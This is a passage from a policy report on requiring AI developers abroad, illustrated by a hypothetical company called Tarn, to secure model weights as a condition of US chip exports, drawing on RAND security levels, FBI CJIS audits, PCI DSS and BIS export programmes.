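RAND closes this loophole at SL4 by limiting the total. It suggests that all the connections out of a protected site should together carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year, with the limit built into the hardware. For Tarn, that would be 1.6 kilobytes per second, enough for about eight users at once. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

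Output limits are much easier to accept for research. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets approved staff run any code on a server that holds the weights but can send out only 400 kilobytes per hour. At that speed, Tarn's full model would take 285 years to copy out, and even a 50-gigabyte version would take 14 years.

### Would FedRAMP High stop a state attacker?

Complying with FedRAMP High would probably not be enough on its own to stop state agencies. RAND includes it in SL4, the first security level meant to stop them, but as only one of about 40 measures, on top of everything in SL1 to SL3. Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies have also suffered serious breaches despite their large security budgets.

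The BIS baseline went further than FedRAMP High by requiring dedicated devices, output limits and staff vetting, but it lacked several parts of SL4. BIS did not require companies to enforce the output limits in hardware, to encrypt weights while the chips were using them or to maintain four independent layers of defence. Nor did it require a security team with experience of defending against state hackers. I think the baseline as a whole is closer to SL3 than to SL4.

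Security at this level is still worth having because criminals and disloyal employees are also plausible thieves, and because a state agency has to spend more time and risk more exposure to steal from a well-defended target. But a rule-setter should not tell the public that a developer at this level is safe from foreign spies.

A developer abroad may also need protection from its own government. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets on their own soil. Tarn's guards and locked doors would not help much if the local police arrived with a warrant for the servers.

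### What compliance costs

Few cost estimates have been published. RAND does not price any of its security levels, though it says cost and effort rise steeply at higher levels. The closest substitute it gives is the size of the security team, which is at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, for SL3 and about 100 people for SL4.

Suppose Tarn has 400 employees and a security specialist costs it $400,000 a year, including overheads. The SL3 team would have 24 people and cost $9.6 million a year, already more than the roughly $7 million Tarn might reasonably spend to protect only itself. The SL4 team would have 100 people, a quarter of Tarn's current workforce, and cost $40 million a year.

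Tarn would pay up to $60 million a year to keep its access to American chips. Meeting SL3 would probably cost no more than that. At SL4, Tarn would have only $20 million left for special hardware, building work and the time its researchers lose to stricter rules. If those cost more, Tarn would turn down the offer.

Delay can cost more than staffing. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Tarn's 20,000 chips need roughly 30 megawatts, so at the same rate, each month spent waiting for building work or approval would cost a new site of that size about $12 million.

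*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. BIS could therefore require windowless server rooms and hardware output limits in any new hall that Tarn's data centre builds, and give existing halls more time to comply.

### Exact measures or results

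The wording of a standard also affects its cost. A prescriptive standard specifies the measures a company must take, such as keeping weights on dedicated devices. An outcome-based standard specifies a result, such as preventing anyone from copying the weights unnoticed, and lets the company choose the method.

Prescriptive rules work best when companies have similar systems. The payment card industry can set detailed rules because shops and banks handle the same kind of data. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for classified contractors were easier to follow because they left little doubt. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one warned that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure.

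Outcome-based rules work better when sites differ. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, where controlling who enters the building would do more good. The American chemical-plant programme therefore set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems. Each plant wrote its own plan to meet them, which the government reviewed.

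But the programme's advice on cyber security went out of date. The Department of Homeland Security issued its guidance in 2009, and a 2020 government audit found that the department had not reviewed or updated the cyber part in more than a decade. Some plants said it was no longer relevant to them. The goal of securing computer systems was still sensible, but plants also needed to know what would count as meeting it. Even an outcome-based standard needs regular revision, and in AI a decade between revisions would be far too long.

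Outcome-based rules also demand more of everyone involved. Small health-care providers struggled to carry out the risk assessments HIPAA required. Reviewers have to judge whether each plan is good enough, and they can disagree.

Such disagreements are a bigger problem when the recipient is abroad. If BIS wants Tarn's data centre to suspend Tarn, it needs a finding that is hard to dispute. An inspector can establish whether Tarn's weights share a machine with another customer's data, but an argument over whether Tarn's security is "adequate" could last months, while Tarn keeps its access.

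For Tarn, the best choice is probably a short list of exact rules, with some flexibility around it. The list would include dedicated devices, a limit on the total output of all research tools based on a tenth of the size of the weights, and a narrow API for the public service. It should also assign each duty, since the data centre controls the guards and the building while Tarn controls the software that reaches the weights. For everything else, BIS could let a company use a different measure if it can prove that the measure achieves the same result, as the payment card industry does. Revising the standard on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, would help keep it from going out of date as the chemical-plant guidance did.

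## Choosing who administers the standard

BIS cannot post inspectors in every country that buys American chips, so it needs another organisation to administer the standard. That organisation needs the authority to enter a developer's premises and act on what it finds, and the expertise to recognise poor security. It should also have little to lose by reporting a breach. Few organisations meet all these criteria.

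The FBI has worked on a similar problem for decades. It runs databases that local police departments and the companies that sell them software both need, though it regulates neither. An officer can use the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), for example, to check whether a driver is wanted or a car is stolen. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Sanction for noncompliance*, the FBI can cancel access for any agency that breaks its rules.

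### From the FBI to a software vendor

The security rules are in the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), named after the division that runs the databases. The FBI applies them through a chain of agreements in which each organisation answers to the one above it.

| Link | Main duties | Hold over the next link |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Runs the databases, issues the policy, audits state agencies | Can suspend or cancel access |
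| CJIS Systems Agency, one per state | Runs the state's security programme, audits local agencies | Approves access |
| Local agency, such as a police department | Follows the policy, screens staff, supervises contractors | Can end the contract |
| Private contractor | Keeps a security programme that meets the policy | Can discipline its employees |

The state agency is often the state police. It can add stricter rules, and it must appoint an officer who approves access and takes ultimate responsibility for security in the state. It cannot outsource the officer's role. The Justice Department fills the state agency's role for federal and tribal agencies that use its network, under its *DOJ CJIN Audit Policy*.

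Users of the databases help to write the policy. An Advisory Policy Board, which represents agencies in the United States and Canada, advises the FBI's director on changes. According to the FBI's *Minutes Criminal Justice Information Services Advisory Policy Board* (2021), the FBI had adopted 98% of the board's more than 2,200 recommendations over 25 years. The board's chair at the time was a county sheriff from Kentucky. Police departments probably accept the rules more readily because their peers had a say in them, but this also gives the departments influence over how strict the rules are.

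Until 1999, the FBI generally let only government agencies manage criminal records. When police departments wanted to hire companies for this work, the FBI wrote a Security Addendum that the departments had to attach to the contract. In an example from the FBI's policy, a police department signs one agreement with its state agency and another with the county's IT department. The county hires a local vendor, and the vendor signs the addendum.

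The FBI never negotiates with that vendor, but the addendum gives it a lot of control:

- The vendor must follow the current policy and every later version.
- The government agency that hired the vendor must report violations to the state officer and the FBI.
- The FBI can suspend or end access, and can audit the vendor's systems one last time after the agreement ends.
- Each of the vendor's employees signs a page accepting that misuse could cost them their job or lead to prosecution.

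Only the FBI can change the wording, so a vendor cannot bargain a small police department down to weaker terms.

### What version 6.1 requires

Version 6.1 of the policy, dated 25 June 2026, is public and 473 pages long, according to SaltyCloud's *CJIS Security Policy* (2026). Most of its requirements come from NIST 800-53, the catalogue that BIS also used for its chip baseline. The FBI's board chose the catalogue's moderate level, while BIS required the stricter FedRAMP High.

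Many of the rules are exact. An agency must disable an account within 30 minutes of discovering that its holder directly threatens the data. It must also keep security logs for at least a year and have independent assessors check its security measures at least every three years.

Version 6.1 mostly corrected and tightened version 6.0, released in December 2024. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists the changes. Agencies must now report a suspected incident internally at once, without waiting to confirm it. They must check for missing software updates monthly instead of quarterly, and encrypt records in transit with 256-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. They must control who leaves a secure building as well as who enters.

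So far, the FBI can punish agencies for breaking only some of these rules. Since October 2024, agencies have risked sanctions for breaching the older requirements and the new ones that the FBI ranks as top priority. They have until the end of September 2027 to meet the rest. Knox Systems' *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* (2026) says that FBI auditors will keep using version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027, and the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Technical Audit 5.9.5 v2.0* (2026) shows that Texas was still using that version in April 2026.

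The board chose the moderate level in June 2021, so making the whole standard enforceable will have taken more than six years. One reason is money. Police Chief Magazine's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization* warns that smaller agencies may lack the resources to comply. In Police Magazine, an employee of Panasonic, which sells computers to police, blamed earlier postponements of deadlines on the federal government's failure to fund the work. Such delays would be harder to justify in a chip scheme, because a developer that can rent 20,000 chips can afford a security team.

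### What the auditors find

The FBI audits the state agencies, and they audit the local ones, usually every three years. For example, the FBI audited Maine's use of NCIC in 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2019. Arkansas audits every law enforcement agency with direct access at least once every three years, according to the *Audit Policy* (2026) of the state's crime information centre, ACIC.

Auditors find many breaches. Officers who look up a criminal record must enter a code for their reason, so that auditors can spot someone checking on a neighbour or a former partner. UCJIS's *TAC 2025 Audits What We Have Seen So Far* (2025), a presentation on Utah's audits, reports that 51% of audited agencies had used incorrect codes and 59% had given vague or incorrect explanations. These are serious gaps in the records, but they do not show that half of Utah's agencies misused the data.

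The Austin Monitor reported that Texas state auditors found several areas of non-compliance at the Austin Police Department, so larger, better-funded departments can evidently fail too.

An FBI audit in June 2025 found that the Washington State Patrol's logs did not record how many bytes its systems had sent and received, according to the agency's *2025 FBI IT Audit Findings* (2025). The same gap would matter more at an AI company. If Tarn's logs had it, an auditor could not tell whether one of Tarn's research tools had sent out a few answers or the whole terabyte of weights.

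The FBI carried out that audit remotely and did not check any local agencies. Skipping them saves money, but it makes the FBI rely more on the state's account of its own users. An administrator's records may look good even if its audits are poor. BIS should therefore visit a few developers itself each year and compare its findings with the administrator's.

### From a finding to suspension

Some organisations use the FBI's criminal records for purposes other than policing, such as checking people who apply to work in schools. The Compact Council, a 15-member body of federal, state and local representatives, oversees this use. Under eCFR's *Assessing compliance*, auditors send the state a draft report, consider its comments and then issue a final version. An agency faces no sanctions after its first review, but it must fix any problems found before the next one.

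After later reviews, a committee decides whether any violation is serious enough to pursue. If so, it has to consider the least action that would ensure compliance. The regulation, published by the Compact Council (2005), then sets out a series of letters:

| Step | Who receives the letter | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of violations | The state official in charge of exchanging these records | 30 days |
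| Probation | The head of the state agency that holds the records | 20 days |
| Final warning | The state official who oversees that agency, with a copy to the governor | 20 days |
| Suspension | The FBI cuts off access for these purposes | None |

Each letter goes to someone more senior, who may be able to find money or staff that the previous recipient could not. The agency can regain access by showing that it has fixed the problems or started a process to fix them.

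These steps allow at least 70 days for replies, plus however long the committee takes to consider them. That delay is reasonable for poor record-keeping but far too long for a leak. At the six-month rate of 63 kilobytes per second, a thief could copy about 380 gigabytes of Tarn's weights in 70 days, roughly three-quarters of a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The Compact Council can also ask the FBI to act immediately to protect the system, and a chip scheme would need a similar emergency power.

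A subcommittee of the Advisory Policy Board evaluates audits of police use of the databases and recommends sanctions, according to the FBI's *The CJIS Advisory Process*. The FBI's minutes from June 2021 list the outcomes for 54 agencies and about 122 audits. The outcomes include commendations, closed cases and letters to increasingly senior officials, but no suspensions.

Some cases had been open for years. The board was still writing to New York's governor about audits from 2014 and to Minnesota's about one from 2015. It was also due to write to the governors of Massachusetts, New Mexico, North Carolina and Puerto Rico. The board accepted all the subcommittee's findings without discussion.

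One meeting is not enough evidence that the FBI never suspends anyone, and many agencies may have fixed problems before their cases reached a governor because of the threat of suspension. But an agency that has seen another state exchange letters with the FBI for seven years has little reason to expect to be cut off suddenly.

The people who recommend the sanctions also have a conflict of interest. In 2021, the subcommittee's chair was a police captain from Oklahoma, which was itself on the list for follow-up. Police officers understand the systems and know which demands are realistic, but they also know that their own state may be audited next.

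### Uneven administrators

The same minutes show large differences between administrators. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was commended in all four areas covered, while four successive audits of Maine's use of NCIC needed follow-up.

Some administrators also have little power over the organisations they oversee. State police can threaten to disconnect a court, but they cannot easily tell judges how to run their computers. In Florida, the board closed the findings about local agencies but put those about courts on hold. A board member warned that state court leaders objected to the policy.

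States can also interpret the same rules differently. In Kentucky, Marshall County classified its 911 dispatch centre as a criminal justice agency, which would help the centre keep its access to NCIC. The county sheriff told WKMS, a local radio station, that the state police disagreed with this classification. Such disputes would be harder to settle between countries, which have no shared court or legislature to decide what a word means.

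Developers might also exploit the differences. Tarn could rent computing power in another country, whereas a police department cannot move to a state with a more lenient administrator. BIS would therefore have to hold administrators to the same standard everywhere and replace any that fall short.

### Cut-offs that harm the public

If the FBI disconnected a whole state, officers there could no longer check NCIC to see whether a driver they had stopped was wanted for murder. Everyone involved knows that the public would bear much of the harm, so a threat to do this is less believable than a threat to use any of the FBI's weaker sanctions.

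A narrower suspension is easier to carry out. The FBI can cut off a vendor while the police department stays connected, or stop an agency's checks on job applicants while its officers continue to use the databases. Kentucky State Police (2025) warn agencies outside criminal justice that they may lose access to criminal history records if they do not stay compliant.

Marshall County officials avoided a cut-off by temporarily giving the county attorney's office management control of the dispatch centre's access. The dispatchers could keep working while a different office took responsibility for the rules.

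For Tarn, the equivalent would be to stop new training runs but let the public service continue, provided the service was not leaking the weights. Tarn's customers would barely notice, but its researchers would fall further behind their rivals every week.

### Payment cards and the merchant's bank

Almost all the organizations that administer and enforce the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) are private companies. Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard and approve assessors. The council leaves enforcement to the brands, which act through the banks that process merchants' card payments.

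A shop has a contract with its bank, and the bank has one with Visa. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop that broke the standard, Visa charges the bank, which recovers the money from the shop under their contract. The American retailer Genesco disclosed a theft of this kind in 2010. Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two banks, the banks recovered the money from Genesco, and Genesco sued Visa to get it back.

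The main difference from the FBI's chain is that the organisation in the middle has money at stake. A bank that overlooks a shop's poor security may have to pay for any resulting theft, especially if the shop goes bankrupt before paying, whereas a state agency that overlooks a police department's poor security pays no fine to the FBI.

The same idea could work on the data centre that rents chips to Tarn. If it charges $2 per chip per hour, Tarn's 20,000 chips bring in about $350 million a year, or $29 million a month. If reporting a breach would lead to a month's suspension, the data centre could save $29 million by keeping quiet. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $58 million for reporting to be cheaper. BIS could impose a loss of that size by delaying the data centre's next delivery of chips.

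PCI DSS has its own conflicts of interest. Merchants usually choose and pay their assessors, and smaller merchants mostly assess themselves. Researchers have also caught approved scanning companies certifying test sites that had serious flaws. Card brands also find it hard to cut off a large company. After a huge theft of card data from Heartland, a major payment processor, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant providers in March 2009. Heartland kept processing payments, and Visa restored it to the list within two months.

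### Certifying a whole country

Under Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal, an international body would certify countries, members could deny chips to uncertified countries, and each government would check its own developers. One advantage is that a national regulator, unlike a private auditor, can obtain a warrant, fine a company and prosecute its managers. The international body would also have far fewer organisations to examine than if it checked developers itself, and would need less access to companies' secrets, which might make governments more willing to join.

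In civil aviation, access to the US market has depended for decades on how well a country's regulator oversees its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates that oversight, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, even if their own safety records were excellent. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, after changing its law and strengthening its regulator. The FAA's approach suits chips, which nobody can recall after delivery, because it blocks expansion without taking away what is already in use.

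This approach makes good companies, including Tarn, suffer for their government's failures. Mexico's airlines waited more than two years, which is a very long time in AI. Meanwhile, a careless developer in a certified country could buy as many chips as it liked until its regulator caught it.

Certification is better at showing whether a government can control its companies than whether the government itself is under any control. A certified government may itself steal model weights. An international inspector could confirm that a country had good laws and an active regulator without learning that its intelligence service was copying the weights.

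Country certification would work best if it were added later. BIS could start by approving individual developers and then reduce its own checks in countries that build a competent regulator.

### The FBI's chain applied to AI

Tarn is most like the vendor at the end of the FBI's chain, because it gets computing power through a data centre much as the vendor gets criminal records through a police department.

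| FBI's chain | Chip scheme |
|---|---|
| FBI | BIS |
| Advisory Policy Board | A board of developers, data centres and independent security experts |
| CJIS Systems Agency | The administrator |
| Police department | Tarn's data centre |
| Private contractor | Tarn |
| Security Addendum | A security annex to Tarn's rental contract |

BIS would write the annex, and neither Tarn nor the data centre could change it. The annex would require Tarn to follow new versions of the standard, admit inspectors and allow a final audit if the contract ended. Because Tarn could not predict what new versions would cost, it would want some protection in return, such as six months' notice of any expensive new rule.

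BIS should consult the board for advice but not involve it in individual cases. Developers know which measures would stop their researchers from working, but they should not help decide whether they or their competitors lose their chips.

The comparison fails in two respects. The FBI runs its databases and can itself disconnect a user, whereas BIS depends on the data centre to switch off Tarn's access. The FBI's chain is also mostly within one legal system. An American vendor's employee who sells criminal records can go to prison, but an employee of Tarn who violates the annex may have committed no crime in Tarn's country.

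### An administrator for Tarn

BIS has three realistic candidates for the intermediary that administers the standard: an agency of Tarn's government, a cloud company (here, the data centre), and a private body that BIS accredits.

| Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Potentially the greatest, but it needs a new law | Probably little at first | May protect a national champion or want the weights |
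| Data centre | Can cut Tarn off within hours, but cannot search its offices without a contract | Strong on buildings and hardware, weaker on Tarn's software | Earns rent from Tarn |
| Accredited private body | Only what the contracts give it | Can specialise and work in many countries | May depend on Tarn for fees |

A government agency is the closest match to the FBI's model. In that model, state agencies are well placed to administer the standard because they already run the network and want their own police to keep using it. Tarn's government has no such system, no AI security law and perhaps nobody who has inspected an AI developer. It might also be reluctant to report the country's most promising technology company to Washington. If its intelligence service wanted to steal Tarn's weights, giving another part of the government detailed information about Tarn's defences could make that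 easier.

The data centre, by contrast, can act quickly and already knows how much computing power Tarn uses. But it guards the building where the weights are stored, so as administrator it would be assessing its own security. A penalty for hiding breaches would reduce its temptation to hide them to keep Tarn's rent, but wouldn't make it any better at inspecting Tarn's software. Cloud companies may also have legal duties to check their customers, which can support an audit but not replace it.

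For Tarn, the best choice is the accredited private body, because it doesn't sell chips or have a national champion to protect. It could employ people who understand both AI systems and state hackers. It could also send the same team to several countries, which would make the results more consistent than those of 50 separate state agencies.

The auditor's independence depends on who hires it. If Tarn could choose its own auditor, auditors would compete for its business, and the strictest would probably lose. BIS should therefore assign the auditor, change it every few years and forbid it to sell Tarn any other service. A common fund could pay for the audits, with the data centre contributing through a charge on its chip purchases. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, it would add less than 1% to the $350 million that Tarn pays in rent.

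The body's weak authority is harder to fix. Its inspectors could not force their way into Tarn's offices, and the local police might keep them out. On this point, BIS should depart from the FBI's model, in which access continues while officials exchange letters. The administrator could issue Tarn a one-year certificate, and the data centre could rent chips to Tarn only while it was valid. If Tarn refused an inspection, or its government blocked one, the certificate would run out.

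The administrator would report breaches to BIS, which would decide how to respond. The administrator could act on its own only if a leak were in progress, by ordering the data centre to suspend Tarn for up to 14 days while BIS investigated. Tarn should be able to appeal to someone other than the auditor who made the finding, because a mistaken suspension would cost the data centre about $1 million a day in rent and Tarn much more.

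## Attaching security conditions to chip exports

American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. Nvidia needs a licence from BIS to ship such chips to certain countries and buyers. The buyer may then need permission from BIS to re-export the chips to another country or transfer them to someone else in its own country. BIS can also refuse to approve the shipment unless the buyer promises to do more than the law requires, such as meet a security standard.

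Even without such promises, the restrictions in BIS's newest chip rule apply from November 2026 to anyone who holds the chips, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). They can also apply after a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own servers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

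BIS's legal authority is weaker when chips stay where they are and only their use changes. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, but WilmerHale doubts that Congress has clearly given it this much power. BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill, which has not become law, to extend its authority. A written promise from the buyer probably avoids some of this difficulty, because BIS can withdraw its approval if the buyer breaks the promise.

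### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user programme, which approves buyers in advance, to data centres. The existing programme covered buyers in China and India. Data centres could apply from any country to which advanced chip exports required a licence, except China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

Applicants had to disclose a lot about themselves. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the disclosures, most of which have a fairly obvious purpose:

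| What the applicant disclosed | What it could help BIS to judge |
|---|---|
| Current and potential customers, unless the law forbade naming them | Whether a foreign military might use the chips |
| Ties to governments, armed forces and organisations on US restricted lists | Who could put pressure on the operator |
| Why it needed each item, and how much computing power each use required | Whether it was ordering extra chips to resell |
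| Guarding, cyber security and rules on staff access | Whether a thief could reach the chips or the systems |
| Network design and service providers | Which outside companies had a way in |
| A plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors | Whether the hardware might contain hidden access |

BIS asked how cloud companies managed their tenants' accounts, but not how the tenants protected their own offices and software. Tarn would have appeared on its data centre's customer list, with a description of its computing needs. Tarn's researchers could have kept the model weights on their laptops without affecting the application.

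According to the Federal Register notice (2024), the applicant's government also had to contact the US Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. A well-run data centre could therefore fail to qualify because its government would not cooperate.

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by the Commerce Department, made the decision. Its other permanent members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee needs a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. If only the four departments vote, one can block an applicant, and three can remove an approved company. This makes a threat of removal more believable than it would be if every department had to agree.

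The committee had 30 days to decide after its members received a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. A department that disagreed with the decision could appeal to a higher committee. A data centre whose application was rejected could still receive chips under ordinary licences, so it lost little by applying.

BIS then sent each successful applicant a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. The conditions could include physical security measures or a ban on supplying large amounts of computing power to countries of concern. BIS could adapt them to each case, but in 2024 it had not published a minimum standard, so operators could not know before applying how much security would be enough.

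As part of the application, someone with the authority to bind the company had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* also required approved data centres to report every six months on their stock of chips, their customers and how those customers were using the computing power.

These conditions could end without any decision about security. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip in a particular country, data centres there no longer had to meet the conditions attached to those chips. A data centre might still hold the same valuable weights, but BIS could no longer control how it protected them.

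### Universal and national status

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. The rule would have exempted small orders, up to a limit of 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per customer each year, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the exemption would have covered about 1,700 H100s per customer each year. Tarn's 20,000 chips come to about 317 million TPP, nearly 12 times the limit.

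BIS also offered two kinds of approval for data centres. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that universal status was for companies based in "Tier 1" countries (the United States and a group of close partners). A company with universal status could build data centres in many countries. National status was for companies based in "Tier 2" countries and depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

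BIS limited where companies with universal status could put their computing power. Suppose an American cloud company owns one million H100s:

| Location | Maximum share | Maximum number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the Tier 1 countries | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside Tier 1 | 7% | 70,000 |

The 50% limit applied only to American companies. To use its full allowance of 250,000 chips outside Tier 1, the company would have had to spread them over at least four countries. If it had used the full allowance, it could have put another 250,000 in Tier 1 countries other than the United States.

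BIS measured these shares in TPP, so newer chips used up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, more than three times that of an H100, so the 70,000 H100s allowed in one country had the same total TPP as about 20,500 B300s.

A company could raise its limit abroad by building more at home. If the cloud company already had 70,000 H100s in Tarn's country and wanted 10,000 more there, it would need about 1,143,000 worldwide. It would therefore have to add roughly 133,000 chips elsewhere, mostly in Tier 1 countries if it had already used its 25%.

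These limits suited the Biden administration's aim of keeping the most important AI infrastructure in the United States and friendly countries, but they did not make any data centre harder to steal from. A company that had reached 7% in one country could not get permission for more chips there by improving its security.

### Counting chips

Companies with either status had to give BIS a count of their chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August. The count covered the chips they had bought, moved and installed, and those they had lost through damage, failure, theft or resale. BIS could then compare successive reports with exporters' sales records.

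Suppose the operator of Tarn's data centre reports 20,000 chips in February, receives 5,000 more by August and says that 200 have failed. The data centre should have 24,800. If inspectors find only 24,300, someone has to explain what happened to the other 500. The operator could hide a theft or an illegal sale by reporting those chips as failures, so BIS also required companies to dispose of old chips in a way that inspectors could verify.

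The data centre also needed a shipping plan with tracking and inspection on arrival, and had to report any theft or tampering in transit within 30 days. It had to show that China and other arms-embargoed countries did not control it or influence its management. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met the security controls BIS had taken from the NIST catalogue. If a company broke the rules, BIS could revoke its status or deny it further chips.

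### Why better security would not have been enough for Tarn

Tarn's local data centre could have applied for national status, but approval might not have helped Tarn much. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Approved data centres needed special permission from BIS to train such a model outside the Tier 1 countries, or to rent computing power to a developer based outside them for training one. If Tarn's model was advanced enough to fall under these controls, the data centre would have needed permission on both grounds, because it and Tarn's headquarters were outside Tier 1.

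Storing the weights would also have been difficult. Outside Tier 1, an approved company could store them only at a site that a Tier 1 company owned or operated and that met the security baseline. Tarn's data centre would not have qualified if it was locally owned and run, however well it protected the weights. Tarn could still have rented computing power to run its finished model and done limited further training on an existing one.

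These restrictions had some justification, since good security cannot stop a government from seizing servers within its borders. But they also weakened the incentive to improve security, because developers like Tarn would also have had to move or find a foreign operator.

### Arguments over the rule

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" such an important technology, and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". It also called for security standards to be in place while other countries were still building their AI industries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or run mass surveillance, but predicted large benefits if trusted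 companies used the technology under secure conditions.

Timing is one of the better arguments for the AI Diffusion Rule, because security costs less when it is built into a data centre from the start. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security requirements.

Industry and several US partners protested the rule. In May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS considered the rule too burdensome for some companies and harmful to American innovation and diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

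The diplomatic objection was stronger against the country tiers than against the security baseline, because a company in Tier 2 could do nothing about its government's relations with Washington. BIS could have dropped the tiers and placement limits and still required large data centres to protect their chips and weights. Compliance would still have been expensive, and some buyers might have looked for Chinese chips, but buyers with good security would have had access to American ones.

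BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, until 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded it, confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still counted, because some parts had written older BIS guidance into the regulations. In 2025, operators therefore had little reason to pay for windowless server rooms just to satisfy BIS.

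### Did BIS approve anyone?

BIS probably never approved a data centre under the programme. It had to add every approved company to a public list in the export regulations. Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both say that the November 2026 rule ended the data centre programme along with the AI Diffusion Rule, but neither firm names a company that lost its approval. This suggests that there were no approvals but doesn't prove it, because a short legal summary might leave out a single one.

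The programme is therefore useful mainly as a design. There is no known case of American inspectors visiting an approved data centre or the committee removing one, so nobody can say how well the conditions would have worked. The voting rules, signed consent to inspections and regular chip counts all look sensible, but they have not been tested on an operator with a reason to cheat.

### H200 chips for China

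Chinese buyers could not join the data centre programme, and BIS reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China with a presumption of refusal. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, while the B300 is far over the limit.

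The exporter applies for the licence and has to provide certifications about both the chips and the buyer. BIS can check some of these much more easily than others:

| Condition | Evidence BIS receives | Where BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than stated | Results from an independent laboratory | United States |
| China gets no more than half as much of a product's computing power as US customers | The exporter's shipping records | United States |
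| No military or other prohibited users | The exporter's confirmation and a list of planned remote users | Partly in the United States, partly in China |
| The buyer screens its customers | A description of the buyer's procedures | Mostly in China |
| The buyer's site is secure | A description of its physical security | China |
| Users do not pass trained weights to undisclosed parties | Assurances obtained through the buyer | China, with great difficulty |

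Chip testing is the easiest part to enforce. The laboratory must be based in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. If BIS loses confidence in a laboratory, it can disqualify it and suspend the exporter's use of the route until the exporter finds another. These tests can prevent Nvidia from accidentally or deliberately shipping a more powerful chip, but they don't cover the buyer's security.

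The 50% limit is also easy to check. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to US customers since the product's launch, it can ship up to 500,000 to China. The limit will grow more slowly once American customers switch to newer chips. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

The security conditions are much vaguer. BIS says the buyer must have "sufficient security procedures", but the certification only requires the exporter to describe the site's physical security. BIS did not specify guards, alarms, response times or any cybersecurity standard. It reviews each application separately, so it can reject a poor description, but it has published no baseline for a buyer to meet or an inspector to apply.

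The rules on customer screening are more specific. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter has to list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. BIS can compare the names with its restricted lists and look for links to the armed forces. A dishonest buyer could still add a customer later or let a listed customer pass access to someone else. BIS would need the buyer's records, or good intelligence, to find out.

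BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications using "any methods it deems appropriate". But the required certifications do not include the buyer's consent to on-site reviews, which every applicant to the data centre programme had to give. BIS could add this condition to an individual licence, but its officials would still need the Chinese authorities' permission to visit. Even if they inspected the fences and counted the chips, they might not learn whether someone had recently copied a model's weights.

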